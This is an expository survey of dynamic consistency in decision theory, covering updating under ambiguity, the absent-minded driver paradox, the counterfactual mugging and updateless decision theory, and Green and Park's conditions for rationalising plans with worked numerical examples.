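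Another drawback arises when the agent consumes over several periods. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that if she values the future recursively, one stage at a time, and her preferences satisfy a standard monotonicity condition, she must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, this means that her dislike of ambiguity cannot weaken as she becomes better off.

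### Letting the plan shape the update

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep Ellsberg's choices and dynamic consistency but give up consequentialism. They require that, after the observation, the act chosen beforehand still be at least as good as any other available act that has the same outcomes in the states the observation rules out. The agent meets this requirement by updating only some of her priors, and which ones she keeps depends on her plan.

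If she planned to bet on black, she discards the priors on which red is more likely than black and updates the rest. After she learns "not yellow", her probability for black lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Black is then worth at least 1/2 and red at least 1/3, so she bets on black. If yellow paid nothing and she planned to bet on red, she keeps the priors on which red is at least as likely as black. Red is then worth at least 1/2 and black may be worth 0, so she bets on red.

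Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option to show that a single posterior of 1/2 for each colour won't do for both versions, even though it would leave her indifferent between black and red and so able to follow either plan. On this urn, suppose she can also take 0.6 for certain after "not yellow". Neither plan changes, because the new option guarantees less than the planned bet (0.6 against 2/3 when yellow pays 1, and 0.2 against 1/3 when yellow pays nothing). But to turn down 0.6 afterwards, she must give black a probability of at least 0.6 in the first version and red at least 0.6 in the second, so her beliefs about the same ball must differ between the versions.

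In their later paper, Hanany and Klibanoff extend the approach to other models, including *smooth ambiguity*, in which the agent attaches probabilities to the priors and dislikes variation in expected utility between them. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the urn has 20 or 40 black balls. After "not yellow", Bayes' rule gives the 20-ball hypothesis a probability of 5/12, or about 0.417. With the colours matched to this urn, their numerical example gives it 0.459 if she had planned to bet on red and 0.376 if she had planned to bet on black. In each case she gives the hypothesis that favours her plan more weight than Bayes' rule does. She needs to do this to keep to the plan, but it is a strange way to respond to evidence. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) instead look for a condition like rectangularity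 that lets this model satisfy both principles.

Hanany and Klibanoff's dynamic consistency is also weaker than dynamic consistency under expected utility. Suppose that yellow pays 1 and the agent divides 3 units between red and black, with at least 1 on red. Her best plan is 2 on red and 1 on black, which is worth 4/3 under every prior. She will keep to it after learning "not yellow" only if her lowest probability for red is then exactly 1/2. In that case 1.5 on each of red and black is just as good, although she strictly preferred the 2 and 1 split beforehand. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule that keeps her a maxmin agent with the same utility function can always prevent a strict preference from turning into indifference.

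### Planning around later preferences

Siniscalchi leaves the agent's later preferences as they are and assumes that she foresees them. In *consistent planning*, an idea he takes from Strotz's 1950s work on changing tastes, she chooses the best plan among those she will carry out. If she will be indifferent between options later, her earlier preference breaks the tie.

Suppose that before the announcement she can swap her bet for a safe option, which pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black and still pays 1 if it is yellow. The safe option guarantees 1/2. Keeping the bet and choosing black would guarantee 2/3, but she knows she would choose red, which guarantees only 1/3. So she takes the safe option, which guarantees 1/6 less than binding herself to black would have.

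Siniscalchi derives consistent planning from an agent's present preferences over whole decision trees, whereas economists often describe it as a game between several selves of one person. Suppose the agent values a later choice between red and black exactly as much as being committed to red, and less than being committed to black. She must then expect to choose red. We can therefore infer her expected choice from her present preferences alone.

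Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, ask when a consistent plan is also optimal. Unlike Siniscalchi's urn agent, theirs may take her whole plan into account after an observation. She then prefers one action to another if and only if she would have preferred it beforehand with the rest of the plan held fixed. The best plan is always consistent in this sense, but an inferior plan can be too, because the agent checks only one observation at a time.

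They prove that every plan that passes is best beforehand if and only if her preferences satisfy *decomposability*. This says that if switching from act a to act a′ only when R happens is no improvement, and switching only when R fails is no improvement, then switching in both cases is no improvement either. P2 implies decomposability, but not the other way round. In their example, an investor will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after an election. She ranks her plans in this order:

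1. the wind farm whoever wins
2. the reactor if the Republican wins, otherwise the wind farm
3. the reactor whoever wins
4. the wind farm if the Republican wins, otherwise the reactor

This violates P2, because whether she prefers the reactor after a Republican win depends on what she would build after a Democratic one. But the ranking is compatible with decomposability, and only the first plan passes the test.

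A maxmin investor who considers changes to her plan one at a time can miss an improvement. Suppose her current plan is worth 0 under each of two priors. Switching projects after a Republican win would add 3 under the first prior and subtract 1 under the second. Switching after a Democratic win would subtract 1 under the first and add 3 under the second. Each switch alone has a worst case of −1, so she makes neither, although making both would be worth 2 under either prior.

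### Asking for less consistency

A fourth response weakens dynamic consistency. Galanis allows the agent to prefer g to f beforehand and f to g afterwards, but only if she would have preferred some mixture of the two to g beforehand. Such an agent, he reasons, at least sees some value in the information that leads her to f. The switch from the black bet to the red one on Ellsberg's urn, under prior-by-prior updating, violates even this weaker condition. Mixing in more of the red bet steadily lowers the guaranteed value, from 2/3 with none of it to 1/3 with all of it, so no mixture is better than her original plan.

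*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* starts from a complaint about prior-by-prior updating, which is that the agent never learns which priors to trust. If one expert thought the observation very unlikely and another expected it, she goes on treating them alike. Under *partial Bayesian updating*, she keeps a prior only if

P(A) ≥ ρ × (the highest probability that any prior gave to A),

where A is what she has learned and ρ is a threshold between 0 and 1. She then applies Bayes' rule to the priors she has kept. With ρ = 0 she keeps them all, and with ρ = 1 she keeps only those that predicted A best. The rule guarantees consistency only in comparisons with a sure outcome x. If she prefers "f if A happens, x otherwise" to x, she must prefer f to x after learning A.

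In the urn example, "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + b, which is at most 1. With ρ = 0.75, she keeps the priors on which b is at least 0.417. Black is then worth at least 0.417/0.75, or about 0.56, and red at least 1/3, so she carries out her plan to bet on black. When yellow pays nothing, her posteriors are the same, so she again bets on black and abandons her plan to bet on red. With any threshold above 1/2 she carries out the first plan and abandons the second, and with any threshold below 1/2 she does the reverse. Unless ρ = 0, the order of evidence can also matter, because an early observation may eliminate a prior that later ones would have supported.

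### Is it irrational to drop the plan?

The main argument that it is irrational concerns the value of information. When yellow pays 1 and there is no announcement, the agent bets on black and has a guaranteed 2/3. With the announcement, she ends up betting on red, which guaranteed only 1/3 beforehand. If she foresees this, she will give up as much as 1/3 to avoid hearing the announcement, even though it is free and true.

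Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must accept either this aversion to information or a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, and that most economists would consider both absurd. Plan-dependent updating avoids the first problem, since the agent gets her 2/3 with or without the announcement. But it has the second, because her choice between red and black depends on a yellow prize that she can no longer win.

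Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results reflect ordinary trade-offs. An agent who could commit to black in advance would have no reason to avoid the announcement. She wants commitment, and staying ignorant is one way to get it.

The two values differ in his earlier example. A prize is behind a left or a right door, and the agent receives a signal about which. The agent has two priors and their mixtures. Under the first prior, signal and prize are both on the left with probability 0.8 and never both on the right. Under the second, they are both on the right with probability 0.8 and never both on the left. Under each, the remaining 0.2 is split equally between the two ways the signal can be wrong. Following the signal therefore wins with probability 0.8 under every prior, while choosing a door without it guarantees only a 0.1 probability of winning.

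Now she sees the signal "left". Under the second prior, this signal can only be a mistake, so the left door may be worth 0. The right door is worth at least 1/9, so she opens it. She does the opposite of whatever the signal indicates, a plan worth 0.2 before she sees it. The signal is thus worth 0.7 to her if she can commit to following it and 0.1 if she can't.

This explains why a foresighted agent might refuse information, or value it less than she otherwise would. It does not make her later preferences more reasonable, and in this case they lead her to bet against a signal she knows is right four times out of five. Hill (2020) rejects the premise of the dispute, arguing that the standard axiom misstates what dynamic consistency requires and that a better formulation removes the conflict with preferences like Ellsberg's.

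Even a dynamically consistent agent may prefer not to receive information. If the urn agent enlarges her set of priors because an announcement is coming, she never drops a plan, but the most she can guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so she would still rather not be told. Li (2015) shows that, among agents who care about how information will be revealed, a dynamically consistent one is averse to partial information if and only if her preferences have a property called *event complementarity*, which is closely related to ambiguity aversion. This is compatible with Galanis's theorem that consistency in one direction makes information valuable, because in Galanis's model what the agent is going to learn does not affect how she ranks acts beforehand.

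## Plans under forgetting and prediction

An agent with one prior and steady tastes who updates by Bayes' rule can still want to abandon her plan. The proof that she will keep to it assumes that she remembers what she has learned and that her payoff depends only on the state and her action. If she forgets, she may not know how much of the plan she has already carried out. If someone can predict her, her payoff after one observation may depend on what she would have done after another.

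### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). He knows that he can't tell the two intersections apart and that, when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

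If he must settle on one action, exiting gives him 0 and continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. When he comes to an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, because his plan takes him through both, and exiting now seems to be worth 2. He wants to change his plan even though his tastes are the same and he has learned nothing. He already knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

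He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p²:

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each intersection is worth 1.25, and the best choice, p = 2/3, is worth 4/3. But this plan does not survive the journey either. Over many trips he would pass the first intersection every time and reach the second on two trips out of three. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore let him believe, with probability α = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5, that he is at the first. If he reconsiders the whole plan from there, its value is

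α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

where 4 − 3p is what he can expect from the second intersection. The best p is now (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3. By this calculation the old plan is worth 1.6 and the new one 1.8. But a driver who used the new plan on every trip would average only 1, against 4/3 for the old one.

His belief also depends on his plan. If he had planned to continue with probability 1/3, he would reach the second intersection less often, α would be 3/4, and he would want to switch to p = 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein show that p = 4/9 is his only *time-consistent* strategy, meaning the only one he would not want to replace on the road. Its expected payoff beforehand is about 1.19, which is less than that of the best plan.

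### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that there is no inconsistency. At an intersection, he can decide only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. He also knows that he will reason the same way at both.

Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. His two options now are:

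- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He gains nothing by departing from the plan, so he can keep to it. Continuing and exiting are tied because the plan is optimal. If he continues with probability p elsewhere, continuing now instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3p at the first intersection and loses him 3 at the second. He reaches the second p times, on average, for every visit to the first, so his expected gain is proportional to (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. This is also the slope of V(p), which is zero at the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any finite problem an optimal strategy passes this kind of test.

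The two sides disagree about what the driver can change when he re-optimises. Piccione and Rubinstein treat only the past as fixed, so if he is at the first intersection, he also controls his choice at the second. Aumann and his colleagues let him control only his present choice. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim to have settled the matter, but they ask why he should regard a change of mind as a single event, with no bearing on what he will do when he later faces identical circumstances.

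The one-choice test also has weaknesses. If the driver cannot randomise, neither of his plans passes it. Under "continue", exiting now is worth 2 and continuing 1. Under "exit", he must be at the first intersection, and he would get 4 by continuing now and exiting at the next. In some problems, a plan that is not the best one passes the test, as Wei Dai (2009) notes in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*.

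The plan also passes the test only if the driver believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another reasonable way to form this belief, dividing the probability of each whole trip equally among its intersections. The driver then believes with probability 2/3 that he is at the first intersection. Exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to continue for certain and the plan fails the test.

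They also show how this second method can cost a person money. Suppose a coin toss determines whether she faces a decision once or twice, and she can't tell the occasions apart. She gives probability 1/2 to facing it only once, so she accepts a bet that pays 1.1 in that case and costs 1 otherwise. If she is offered the bet on every occasion, she wins 1.1 or loses 2 with equal probability. If she instead counted occasions, as in the calculation of 3/5, she would give probability 1/3 to facing the decision only once and refuse the bet.

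The shift in belief would occur even if the driver had no choice to make. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry consider a passenger in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection. Before the trip, the probability that the car will reach the second intersection is 1/2. At an intersection, by the same counting method, the passenger assigns probability 1/3 to already being at the second one, so the probability that the car reaches it at all is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Her estimate rises, although she has received no new information, because a long trip includes more intersections at which she can make the estimate than a short one does.

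Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes rewriting the problem so that nobody faces the same decision twice on one path. The driver becomes two agents, either of whom may act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to continue with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the rewritten game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no absent-minded driver can achieve.

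Forgetting can make an agent want to abandon her plan even when she never faces the same decision twice. The following example takes its structure, but not its numbers, from Piccione and Rubinstein. An agent sees how a fair coin lands but will soon forget. She can stop at once and get 2 after heads or 1 after tails, or she can go on and later guess how the coin landed, getting 3 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Her best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails and guess tails, which has an expected payoff of 2.5. Once she has seen heads, however, she would rather go on and guess heads.

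Battigalli, one of the critics, allows her to change only her present action here, because by the time she guesses she will not know that the plan has changed. If she goes on, she will guess tails and get nothing, so she should stop as planned. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that people can sometimes pass on an instruction when they cannot pass on the facts behind it. An officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to order them to fire. This is true, but an agent who can leave herself the instruction "guess heads" could have planned to do so from the start and earned 3 whichever way the coin fell. In that case, the plan worth 2.5 was best only because the description of the problem left out this option.

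### The counterfactual mugging

Nobody predicts the driver's choices, and any problem he meets is of his own making, as the entry *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* on the rationality forum LessWrong points out. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) adds a predictor, Omega, which is always honest and can tell what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, provided that she would have paid on tails. The agent knows nothing about the game until Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. She will never meet Omega again.

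| What she would do on tails | Heads | Tails | Expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If utility is proportional to money, paying is worth 4,950 before the toss. After the request, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0.

In the equivalence proof, the action after each observation appeared in only one term of the sum. Write s(T) for what she would do on tails. Her value beforehand is

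V(s) = ½ × prize(s(T)) + ½ × payment(s(T)),

where the prize is 10,000 or 0 and the payment is −100 or 0. The action on tails appears in both terms, so she cannot maximise them separately. By refusing, she raises her payoff on tails by 100 and lowers her payoff on heads by 10,000.

Paying can be the better plan even if Omega is not a perfect predictor. Suppose Omega is right with probability r, both about people who would pay and about people who would refuse. Beforehand, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

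Keeping to the plan is harder to defend in the mugging than in the driver's case. Piccione and Rubinstein appeal to a minimal principle of rationality, that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless her information or tastes change. This principle supports the driver who sticks to 2/3, but not the agent facing Omega, because she has learned that the coin landed tails.

### The case for paying

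Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a rule under which the agent pays. He wrote it for an AI that must decide what its own program should output for each input. The AI works out what would follow from each output in every world it cares about, including worlds that its input seems to rule out, and it never replaces its prior with a posterior. The proposal came to be called *updateless decision theory*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that chooses all the outputs together. Let f be a complete assignment of outputs to inputs, and let M(f, E) be the probability of history E if the agent follows f:

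EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summing over possible histories E.

The agent finds the f with the highest value and, when input X arrives, does what f assigns to X.

An agent of this kind still responds to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white, and before each draw the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red. The rule with the best expected score before the first draw divides the number of red balls left by the total number left. After three reds in a row, she therefore says 2/7, as a Bayesian would. Her predictions after one sequence of draws do not affect her score after another, so she can maximise each term of the expected score separately, and the two methods agree. They can differ when the terms cannot be maximised separately. The updateless driver maximises V(p) again at each intersection and gets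 p = 2/3, without needing any belief about which intersection he has reached.

One commenter on Nesov's post argues that the agent should pay because, before hearing the result of the toss, she should want to be someone who pays on tails, and she can be such a person only if she does pay when tails comes up. The argument makes a doubtful inference from the disposition being good to the act being rational. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects this inference using a case in which a predictor has put $1 million in a transparent box if it expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still thinks that taking both is rational, because an agent who can see what is in the boxes always gets $1,000 more by doing so. He thinks one-boxers do well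 because the predictor rewards irrationality.

A symmetrical version of the mugging makes refusal look worse. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays ends up with $9,900 for certain, and one who always refuses ends up with nothing. Yet after either result, refusing saves her $100, because the prize depends only on what she would have done on the other result. In the original game, she could defend refusing by saying that she happened to lose the toss, but that defence fails here because she faces the same request on both results.

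*Resolute choice*, a term from the philosopher Edward McClennen, offers a less radical reason to keep to a plan. A resolute agent carries out her plan because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently when deciding afresh. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that a past decision seems to have authority over the agent. It does not physically force her to act, and she remains in rational control when she follows it. The driver can be resolute because he made a plan in the bar, but the agent in Nesov's story made no plan. To pay on grounds of resoluteness, she must treat a plan she would have made as if she had made it, and it is less clear why that plan should have authority over her.

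*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes paying as a way of cooperating with one's past self. This view makes the same recommendations as an updateless theory, but the reason for them comes from outside the theory of rational choice. Someone who accepts it can pay while agreeing that, after the toss, refusing maximises expected utility.

### The case for refusing

The agent has a reason to refuse, since she knows that the coin landed tails and that paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Nesov adds that she can ignore any parallel worlds in which it landed heads. Two standard ways of calculating expected utility also support refusing. *Causal decision theory* counts what an action would bring about, and *evidential decision theory* counts what it would be evidence for. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent who follows either one refuses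 when Omega asks, but would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

She is therefore dynamically inconsistent. If she heard about the game in advance, she would give up almost $4,950 to bind herself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses. After tails, she would then lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing, so she pays. But the contract changes her payoffs, so it does not show that she should pay without one.

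Her defenders can say that she loses only because she had no chance to sign. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) use this defence in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* for problems with infinitely many decisions, where standard decision theory leads agents to disaster if they cannot bind themselves. They hold that such a disaster does not count against a decision rule if agents who could bind themselves would avoid it. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

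One difficulty is that this defence would also excuse faulty updating. The doctor turns down a free test because she knows that she would misread a positive result. She would take it if she could bind herself to treat only after such a result. Her loss, like the refuser's, occurs only because she can't bind herself, but few people would conclude that there is nothing wrong with how she updates. A defence of refusal therefore needs a further reason why Bayes' rule is right and hers is wrong. One candidate is that the doctor's later belief misjudges the evidence, while the agent facing Omega is correct that the coin landed tails.

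### Which prior should an updateless agent use?

An agent who pays Omega has to say how much of her knowledge she is setting aside. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrates this with a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If q is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − q) beforehand and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33.

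Suppose that her prior for No-mega was 0.5, and that she then meets Omega, which tells her that the coin landed tails. If she decides from her original prior, she refuses because of No-mega, a rival predictor that she now knows she has not met. If she takes account of meeting Omega but not of the toss, she pays. If she takes account of both, she refuses. Nesov's figure of 4,950 depends on the second approach, which is the natural way to read his story, but the instruction not to update does not by itself require it.

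The difficulty is worse if the agent plans from an earlier prior. Her earliest prior may rest on almost no knowledge of the world, and if it gave a hypothesis too much weight, evidence can never reduce that hypothesis's influence. This does no harm in cases like the urn, where updateless and Bayesian agents act alike. But when payoffs depend on what she would do in other situations, she may keep making sacrifices for possibilities she has long known to be false.

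The same question arises with mathematical knowledge. Omega could use the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for money if the digit is odd and offering the prize if it is even. Before calculating the digit, the agent might give each case a probability of 1/2. Once she has calculated that it is odd, she knows it could not have been even, and it is unclear whether she should still pay for the sake of the even case. Dai's proposal requires probabilities for such mathematical statements, but he leaves open how to assign them.

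Instead of using her earliest prior, an agent could choose the best plan according to her current beliefs and bind herself to it. She would pay if Omega tossed the coin after she had bound herself, and refuse if it had already landed tails, as it has in Nesov's story. So whether she pays depends on when she first thought about the problem. If she binds herself too early, she is also stuck with a plan based on whatever she wrongly believed at the time.

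## Which plans a utility function can rationalise when evidence arrives in sequence

The doctor, the urn agent and the driver all had known utilities, and the question was which plan they should adopt or keep. The inverse problem is to determine whether some utility function rationalises a given plan. Green and Park test this by comparing each evidential state only with those that can come immediately after it. If the observations stop after a fixed number of steps, a plan passes the test exactly when such a utility function exists. If the observations never stop, whether one exists can also depend on the agent's prior, which Green and Park overlooked.

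According to Green, in *Reconciling Some Conflicting Evidence on Decision Making under Uncertainty*, many people learn in an orderly way. A doctor takes the patient's history first, even when the illness is obvious, and each later question divides the remaining possibilities further, so the evidential states form a tree. To know the whole plan, a researcher must also know what the doctor would have done if she had had to act at an earlier stage instead of asking more questions. Emergencies sometimes reveal this. Green imagines a Sherlock Holmes who is confident of solving a case but would tell the police to arrest Moriarty at once if another crime were imminent, and a surgeon who must operate without an X-ray because the hospital has run out of dye. Otherwise the researcher has to rely on what people say they would have done, and Green concedes that this is a generous assumption about the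 data.

### Three conditions on a plan

When the agent reports ties, ζ(z) is a set of actions, and Green and Park impose three conditions at every evidential state z. In these conditions, x is any evidential state that can immediately follow z.

1. *Existence of an optimum*: she reports at least one action.

   ζ(z) ≠ ∅

2. *Dominance-inclusiveness*: if she would report a after every possible next observation, she also reports it now.

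   If a ∈ ζ(x) for every x, then a ∈ ζ(z).

3. *Dominance-restrictiveness*: if she would report a after every possible next observation, but would leave out b after at least one of them, she leaves out b now.

   If a ∈ ζ(x) for every x, and b ∉ ζ(x) for some x, then b ∉ ζ(z).

For example, suppose the opera-goer would report only home after one announcement in the newspaper, and home and the opera as tied after the other. Then, before she reads the paper, she must report home (by the second condition) and must not report the opera as tied with home (by the third).

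The conditions combine into one. If the sets ζ(x) have any actions in common across all x, she must report exactly those actions now. Otherwise, she may report any non-empty set now.

If she names a single action at each evidential state, the third condition follows from the second, and the conditions reduce to immediate-dominance consistency. Of the opera-goer's 27 possible single-action plans, 21 satisfy it. The other six assign the same action to both announcements and a different one to the start. When she can report ties, only 121 of the 343 possible plans pass. A smaller share passes because the sets of actions she reports at the two announcements can easily overlap, and whenever they do, her report at the start must be exactly that overlap.

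### Why a rationalisable plan must pass

Suppose that some utility function rationalises the odd opera-goer's plan of choosing the opera now but staying at home after either announcement. After the first announcement, home must then be better than the opera by some positive amount d₁, and after the second by some positive amount d₂. Let p be the probability of the first announcement. Averaging over the two announcements gives

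U(home) − U(opera) = p d₁ + (1 − p) d₂.

This is positive, so home is now the better action, contrary to her plan. The argument does not depend on the value of p or of any utility, so no choice of these values can rationalise her plan.

The averaging step is the *law of iterated expectation*, which Green and Park's Theorem 1 applies at every evidential state. If a is at least as good as every other action after each observation, it is at least as good on average, which gives dominance-inclusiveness. If it is also strictly better than b after one observation of positive probability, it is strictly better than b on average, which gives dominance-restrictiveness. The step requires that exactly one of the possible next observations will occur, as in a tree.

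Each condition concerns only one further observation, but together they also constrain choices across several observations. Suppose that if the opera-goer hears the first announcement, she will then read a review, which may be good or bad, and that if she hears the second, she will read nothing more. If she would stay at home after either review and after the second announcement, the conditions require her to choose home after the first announcement, and therefore at the start as well. We can work back in the same way from any finite set of evidential states that together cover all the possibilities.

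Expected utility is not the only theory whose plans pass, though an agent who maximises Chew's *weighted utility* can fail.

### Finding utilities for a small plan

The converse is less obvious. Passing the test depends only on which actions coincide, and it is not clear why this should guarantee that suitable numbers exist.

Consider an opera-goer who would go to the opera now, stay at home after announcement 1 and go to the concert after announcement 2. She passes because her two later actions differ. It may seem strange that she would choose the opera now when she would not choose it after either announcement. But if the opera is fairly good in both cases, while each of the other actions is very good in one case and poor in the other, the opera is a sensible choice for someone who does not yet know which case she is in. These utilities have that pattern:

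| Action | Announcement 1 | Announcement 2 | Average, with probability 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Home | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Concert | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The opera has the highest average, home is best in the first column, and the concert is best in the second, so the utilities rationalise her plan.

Now suppose that she gives announcement 1 a probability of 0.9. Home is then worth 0.9 at the start, more than the opera's 0.7, so the same utilities no longer work. We can fix this by lowering the value of home after announcement 2 from 0 to −3. Home is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 at the start, while the opera is still worth 0.7 and the concert is worth 0.1. Her choice after either announcement stays the same, because home was already the worst action after announcement 2.

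Any value below −2 would have worked. If the probability of announcement 1 were 0.99, the value would have to be below −29, and at 0.999, below −299. The utilities can always offset the prior, but they may have to be more extreme when an observation is less likely.

Green uses a formulation that explains why the repair is always possible. For each action a and each event B, let

μ_a(B) = Σ P(w) u(a, w), summing over the states w in B.

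The expected utility of action a given B is μ_a(B) / P(B). Every action has the same divisor, so the best action is the one with the largest μ_a(B). Choices depend only on the products of probability and utility. In the first version of the example, the products are 0.35 and 0.35 for the opera, 0.5 and 0 for home, and 0 and 0.5 for the concert. To get utilities for another prior, we divide each product by the new probability of its state. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the utilities are about 0.39 and 3.5 for the opera, about 0.56 and 0 for home, and 0 and 5 for the concert. These utilities differ from those in the first repair but rationalise the same plan.

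So if a plan on a finite tree is rationalisable, it is rationalisable with every prior that gives each observation a positive probability. An observer who sees only the plan and allows any state-dependent utility function therefore learns nothing about which of these priors the agent holds.

In a related paper, *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) show that any behaviour in a laboratory experiment is consistent with standard updating if nothing restricts what subjects conjecture about the experiment's design. This includes behaviour that suggests overconfidence or beliefs that are too slow to change. Standard updating does have testable implications when the procedure restricts these conjectures, and they think a procedure can plausibly do so by generating the information during the experiment.

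### The general construction

Green and Park find the utilities by starting at the root of the tree and working forward, giving each action a value V at each evidential state. At the root, every action in the plan gets 0 and every other action gets −1. Each later step must meet two requirements. First, the average of an action's values after the possible next observations, weighted by the probabilities of those observations, must equal its present value. Second, the actions with the highest value at each new evidential state must be the ones in the plan. A process that meets the first requirement is a *martingale*.

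Let M be the highest value at the present evidential state. There are two cases.

If at least one action is in the plan whatever is observed next, the highest value stays at M. By the three conditions, the actions that the plan includes after every possible next observation are exactly the ones it includes now, so their value stays at M. An action that the plan includes after only some of those observations has a value below M now. Its value rises to M after the observations where the plan includes it, and falls after the others by enough to keep its average equal to its current value.

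If there is no such action, the highest value rises to M plus a small increment. Each action gets this new value after the observations where the plan includes it, and its value falls after the others. There is always at least one other observation, because the plan never includes the same action after all of them. The increment matters for an action that is best now but will be best after only some observations. Its value must fall after the others, so it must be able to rise above M after the observations where it is best.

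In both cases, an action that the plan includes after none of the next observations keeps its present value.

For the opera-goer with equal probabilities, the opera starts at 0 and the other two actions at −1. No action appears after both announcements, so the highest value rises, and the first increment is 1. Home gets 1 after announcement 1 and must get −3 after announcement 2, since the average has to be −1. The concert gets the reverse:

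| Action | Start | Announcement 1 | Announcement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Concert | −1 | −3 | 1 |

The planned action has the largest number in each column. If she learns nothing further, the last two columns are her utility function. Her expected utilities at the start are the numbers in the first column, because the construction preserved the averages.

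To see how ties work, suppose that after announcement 1 she also learns whether the evening will be wet or dry, each with probability 1/2. She would report only home if it is wet, and home and the opera as tied if it is dry. Home appears in both reports, so the highest value stays at 1. The opera is at 0 and must rise to 1 if the evening is dry, so it must fall to −1 if it is wet to keep the average at 0. The concert stays at −3.

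If she had reported home and the opera as tied right after announcement 1, both would have been worth 1 at that point. The opera would then have to be worth less than home on a wet evening, but the same as home on a dry evening and on average, which is impossible. Dominance-restrictiveness excludes this plan.

On a finite tree, the construction stops at the last observations after finitely many steps, so every consistent plan is rationalisable, with or without ties.

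### When the observations never end

Economists also want to study an agent who never stops learning, for instance to ask whether her beliefs about an event will approach certainty. A state is then an infinite sequence of observations, so the construction has no last step. The natural way to obtain a utility function is to take the limit of the values V along each sequence.

Green and Park state two theorems for this setting. Theorem 2 is that, for any consistent plan and any prior that gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability, some utility function rationalises the plan with that prior. The utilities have no lower limit, but they never exceed 2 because Green and Park choose the increments 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2.

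By Theorem 3, the utilities can also have a lower bound if we can choose the prior. We make very bad states less bad and more probable, keeping the products of probability and utility in the same proportions. In the small example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, home was worth −3 after announcement 2. We divide every utility in that column by 3 and multiply the probability of announcement 2 by 3. The probabilities become 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. Home is now worth 1 and −1, the opera 0.7 and about 0.23, and the concert 0 and about 0.33. The ranking of the three actions stays the same at the start and after each announcement.

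In their introduction, Green and Park claim the equivalence only for finite sets of states and actions, although these theorems are more general. They call it an open question whether the equivalence holds more widely. They were right to be cautious, because according to a note in Borhani and Green's reference list, the proof of Theorem 2 is sound only for finite plans, and Shmaya and Yariv had privately given a counterexample to both theorems.

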